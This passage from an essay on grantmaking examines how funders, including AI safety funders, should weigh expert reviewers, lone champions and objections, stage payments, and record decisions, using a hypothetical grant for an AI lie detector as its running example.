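These results don't show that low scores are meaningless. The directors had read the reviewers' comments and the applicants' replies, and they presumably chose the most promising of the low-scoring proposals. Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't see what the rejected projects would have produced, and five years is too short to tell whether any of the funded ones will transform the energy sector.

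Investors have a similar choice. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues found in *Catching outliers* that major venture capital firms let one enthusiastic partner approve an early-stage investment but use a majority vote for later ones. The firms reason that the best young companies may be outstanding in one respect and flawed in others, so a vote would reject them.

*How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) compares choosing by average score with choosing by highest score, using records from a programme that invests in start-ups. The programme chose companies by average score. The paper compares 48 companies that the programme chose but the highest-score rule would have rejected with 63 that the programme rejected but the highest-score rule would have chosen. The 48 were less likely to go out of business and more likely to raise further money, but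 there was some evidence that the highest-score rule would have found more of the very big successes.

That comparison is biased against the highest-score rule. The programme had invested in the 48 companies but not in the 63, so its money and support may explain some of the difference in survival. The big successes among the 63 are more impressive because they came without that help.

It makes sense for the foundation to accept one reviewer's strong support as enough when the grant is small and the worst outcome is wasted money. It should look for broader support when the grant is large or the work could do lasting harm. The Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* suggests formalizing the single-supporter approach with a "golden ticket", which lets a reviewer guarantee funding for one application whatever the others think. Brezis (2007), in *Focal randomisation*, proposes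 a lottery for projects on which reviewers disagree. This would also give the foundation the random comparison described earlier, though most foundation boards would dislike having to explain a lottery.

### When one objection should win

Five reviewers give the detector a 60% chance of success. A sixth read the transcripts, concluded that every lie in them is role-play, and gives it 5%. The average is 51%, so the foundation would fund the project. But the sixth reviewer's objection gets one-sixth of the weight only because there are six reviewers, regardless of whether it is true.

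The foundation should estimate the probability *q* that the sixth reviewer is right. The project's chance of success is then 60% − 55% × *q*, which falls below the necessary 40% when *q* is above about 36%. If the other five reviewers never opened the transcripts, *q* is probably far higher than 36%. If they read the transcripts and can explain why the lies are real, *q* may be much lower.

A lower *q* is enough to justify refusing a grant when the objection is about harm. Suppose a project would otherwise gain $3 million, but the objector sees a 10% chance that it will cause $300 million in damage. If the objector is right, the expected damage is $30 million, so the foundation should refuse the grant if it thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the objector is right.

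An objection to one replaceable part of the plan shouldn't decide the outcome, however strongly the reviewer feels about it. A low score with no reason attached shouldn't either, but the officer should phone the reviewer and ask why they gave it.

### When to back a minority view

The same reasoning can favour a lone supporter. Suppose three reviewers think a $2 million project will achieve nothing, while a fourth thinks it has a 10% chance of producing something worth $100 million. If the foundation gives the fourth reviewer a one-in-four chance of being right, the expected benefit is $2.5 million and the project is worth funding. If the reviewers had instead scored the project 5, 2, 2 and 2 on a five-point scale, the average would be 2.75 and the foundation would probably reject it.

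Anyone can justify funding a proposal by imagining a large enough benefit, so the champion should be able to say what the other three have missed and name a cheap early test that would show who is right.

The foundation should also check why the champion is enthusiastic. Fitzgerald and Ray found that judges working alone scored start-ups 8% to 11% higher when the founders shared their gender, ethnicity or education. The effect was no longer detectable after judges interviewed the founders together and discussed them. Scores from judges who shared one of these traits with the founders also predicted success less well, so those judges don't seem to have had useful inside knowledge.

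Reviewers may also hide their support. In *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*, Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek (2014) model a committee whose members are blamed if they vote for an innovation that fails. Members of drug approval panels face this problem, because people will remember a vote for a drug that kills someone. A foundation could tell its reviewers that it expects most of the unusual projects it backs to fail, and keep their votes anonymous outside the foundation.

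### Releasing the money in stages

The foundation doesn't have to choose between $2 million and nothing. It can pay for the project in stages and make each payment depend on a crux:

| When | Payment | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $150,000 | Applicants and critics agree on the test lies |
| After three months | $850,000 | The detector passes an outside lab's test on unfamiliar lies |
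| After a year | $1 million | A developer agrees in writing to try it |

If the foundation committed the full amount at the start, it would expect to lose $500,000, as calculated earlier. If it instead stopped funding projects that failed a three-month test, it would expect to gain about $570,000, assuming as before that 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones pass. Most bad projects would then cost it $150,000 instead of $2 million.

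The second condition improves the expected result by only about $2,000 if 95% of the projects that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail have a developer's agreement by then. Stopping failures early saves $56,000 on average, but stopping good projects by mistake costs $54,000. The foundation would do better to discuss a missing agreement than to end the grant automatically.

Funding in stages has other drawbacks. A good engineer may not leave a permanent job for three months of guaranteed funding, and applicants who know the test will tailor their work to passing it. The foundation can reduce the first problem by promising a few months' notice before it stops paying, and the second by agreeing with applicants on the kinds of lies the test will include, then keeping the specific lies secret from them.

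ARPA-E staff can end, shrink or expand projects while they are under way. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that staff made changes often, especially to timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or budget was cut were less likely to produce early results, which may be because staff had correctly identified weak projects or because the cuts weakened them. Funding in stages also lets a funder expand projects that do well, so the foundation should decide in advance what result would make it offer more than $2 million.

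### Whether advice changes decisions

All this effort is wasted if the foundation listens politely and then does what it had planned to do. Psychologists measure how far people take advice by asking for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and letting them revise:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they adopt it completely. If the person and the adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight is 0.5. Across 129 sets of experimental data covering about 17,000 people, the average weight was 0.39. It rose to 0.48 when people believed the advice was good.

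Discounting the panel that much could change whether the foundation funds the detector. If the foundation starts at 30% and the panel says 55%, giving the panel a weight of 0.39 moves the foundation's estimate to just under 40%, so it declines. A weight of 0.5 moves the estimate to 42.5%, so it funds the project. A panel should often get even more weight than that. If the foundation is about as accurate as one expert and its errors are independent of the panel's, six experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 should get a weight of about 0.63.

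In most of these experiments, strangers exchanged numerical estimates through a computer, such as the distance between two cities. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that discounting advice makes more sense in ordinary life, where people who trust too easily can be seriously harmed. A grant officer has some reason for this caution, since advisers may have their own interests in the decision. But the foundation has already checked its panel for conflicts of interest, so it shouldn't also discount the panel's advice for that reason.

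In related experiments, people who received several opinions gave more weight to those close to their own. An officer who likes the detector may likewise treat the critic as an outlier. It would help if a colleague who hasn't seen the officer's estimate combined the answers.

In field studies, research findings have changed what some public officials do and believe, but not all. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues invited a random group of Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Attending raised the share of towns using such letters by ten percentage points, from 32%. Of those invited, 37.9% came, so the invitation raised adoption by about four points. In a separate experiment on early childhood programmes, officials on average changed their beliefs when they learned a study's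 result, but about a quarter didn't change them at all.

Cities don't always act on their own trials either. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to letters and emails. The cities adopted 27% of the changes overall, and the rate was only slightly higher for changes with clear positive results (30%) than for those that had appeared to make things worse (25%).

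Adoption depended on whether the city already sent the letter. Cities adopted 67% of changes to existing communications but only 12% of new ones, which somebody would have had to add to the routine and keep sending. Forecasters had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, not 55. City staff said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful things.

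These officials received measured results, which are more convincing than experts' opinions about a plan, so a funder might respond even less to a panel. Or it might respond more, since it asked for the advice. Either way, the foundation should put the panel's answers into a document it already uses. If its board votes on a two-page memo, the first page should give the panel's estimate and strongest objection, with a space where the officer must explain any decision that goes against them.

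ARPA-E's directors were 19 percentage points more likely to fund a proposal if its average review score was one point higher on the five-point scale. But they might have liked the same proposals without the reviews, so this doesn't show that the advice changed their minds.

### How AI safety funders use outside advisers

AI safety funders give their advisers very different amounts of power. Staff at Coefficient Giving and ARIA consult outside experts and then make their own recommendations, while AISI convenes a panel.

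The Survival and Flourishing Fund delegates more of the decision. Funders and recommenders, the temporary grantmakers mentioned earlier, give numerical estimates of the marginal utility of funding each organisation, meaning how much good a further sum would do there. These estimates suit budgeting better than a score out of five, because an organisation may make excellent use of its first $200,000 and little use of the next million.

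According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, recommenders in 2025 worked in a main track, a freedom track and a fairness track. An organisation's total was the sum of the recommendations from the three tracks and a "Synthetic Mean Recommender". Only applicants already approved for a separate Speculation Grant were guaranteed eligibility. For 2026, the fund planned six recommenders for a main track of $10 million to $20 million, according to its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

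In earlier rounds, an organisation's funding depended on who most wanted to fund it, not on a vote. This is close to the champion rule that venture capital firms use for young companies. This approach protects unusual work, but it is riskier for projects that could do harm, because people who object can't stop them.

A description of a process doesn't show that it picks better grants. Testing that would require comparing recommenders' estimates with what the organisations later achieved, including those that got nothing from the fund. Goldstein and Kearney found little evidence on which selection method works best even for public research agencies, because agencies are reluctant to experiment with their own procedures.

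### The dispute over deference

Some of these funders rely heavily on specialists, and people disagree about whether they should. One reason to defer is that a grant officer who has spent a week on lie detection will usually know less than someone who has spent five years on it. Another is that the experiments on advice suggest people more often listen too little than too much. An officer who overrules the panel on whether the method would work should be able to point to something the panel missed.

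The argument against deferring to an expert is that other funders may then defer in turn. One foundation funds a project because a respected researcher likes it, a second because the first did, and a third because two foundations already have. The applicants can now list three funders, but only one person has assessed the method. In the formula for correlated experts, *r* is 1, so the three funders' decisions count as a single assessment.

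If five funders each judge 70% of proposals correctly, and they judge independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. If four of them copy the first, that falls to 70%, yet their verdict looks more convincing because it's unanimous.

Because results in this field take years, funders may find it especially tempting to treat an expert's agreement with them as evidence that the expert's advice is good. Jaquiery (2021) tested experimentally whether people who get no feedback judge advice this way, and found moderate evidence that they do. Someone who chooses advisers by agreement will gradually end up with advisers who share their views, and will feel better informed with each one they add.

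Deference also makes unusual proposals less likely to be funded. If each of five funders has an independent 30% chance of liking a strange proposal, there is an 83% chance that at least one will fund it. If all five defer to the same expert, who also has a 30% chance of liking it, the chance is only 30%. But independent decisions also make bad proposals more likely to be funded, which for dangerous proposals is the unilateralist's curse described earlier.

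The two sides are partly talking about different things. A funder can change its estimate a lot after consulting experts and still tell other funders its original estimate. It might write, "We put this at 30% ourselves and at 50% after talking to two people who build detectors," and name the two if they agree. The next funder can then see that the 50% reflects those two people's views and consult someone else.

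That deals with the counting problem, but unusual work needs separate funding. A foundation could set aside a tenth of its budget for reversible projects that one well-informed person champions but the panel as a whole would reject. The experts would lose little influence over the rest of the budget, and the foundation would find out whether its panel has been rejecting good ideas.

### Keeping a record

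A funder can't learn whether its consultations help if it remembers only what it decided. Fitzgerald and Ray could compare decision rules because the start-up programme had kept more than 18,500 scores, with judges' comments, for over 7,000 applicants, and the researchers could follow the ones it rejected. Few funders need that much, but a page per proposal is manageable. For the detector, it might read:

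| What to write down | Example |
|---|---|
| The question and when it resolves | Catches 80% of unfamiliar lies in an outside test by March 2029 |
| Estimate and decision before consulting | 30%, decline |
| Each expert's first and last answers, with reasons | 60%, then 45% after reading the pilot transcripts |
| What the experts have in common | Two of them trained in the same laboratory |
| Estimate after consulting | 45% |
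| Decision, and what changed it | Pay for the first stage, because the critic accepted the test |
| Outcome, whether or not the foundation funded it | Filled in at each stage and in March 2029 |

The officer should fill in the second row before anyone replies, since people easily persuade themselves that they agreed with the experts all along.

Once projects finish, the foundation can score its estimates from before and after consulting by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. If the detector succeeds, the original 30% estimate scores 0.49 and the revised 45% estimate scores 0.30, so consulting made the estimate more accurate. If the detector fails, the scores are 0.09 and 0.20, so consulting made it less accurate. The foundation can compare average scores over many projects to see whether consulting improves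 its estimates overall.

Even if 45% were exactly right every time and 30% always too low, the foundation would need about 340 independent outcomes for an 80% chance of telling the two apart at the usual 5% significance level. That is another reason for funders to pool their data, which they can only do if they ask similar questions and record the answers the same way.

The reasons for a decision are useful much sooner. If the foundation changed its mind because an expert said that another lab had given up on the same method, an officer can find out within weeks whether that was true. After twenty grants, the foundation will know which advisers are usually right and whether it ever acts on what they say. It should also follow up on the proposals it turned down, starting with a short email to the applicants a year later.
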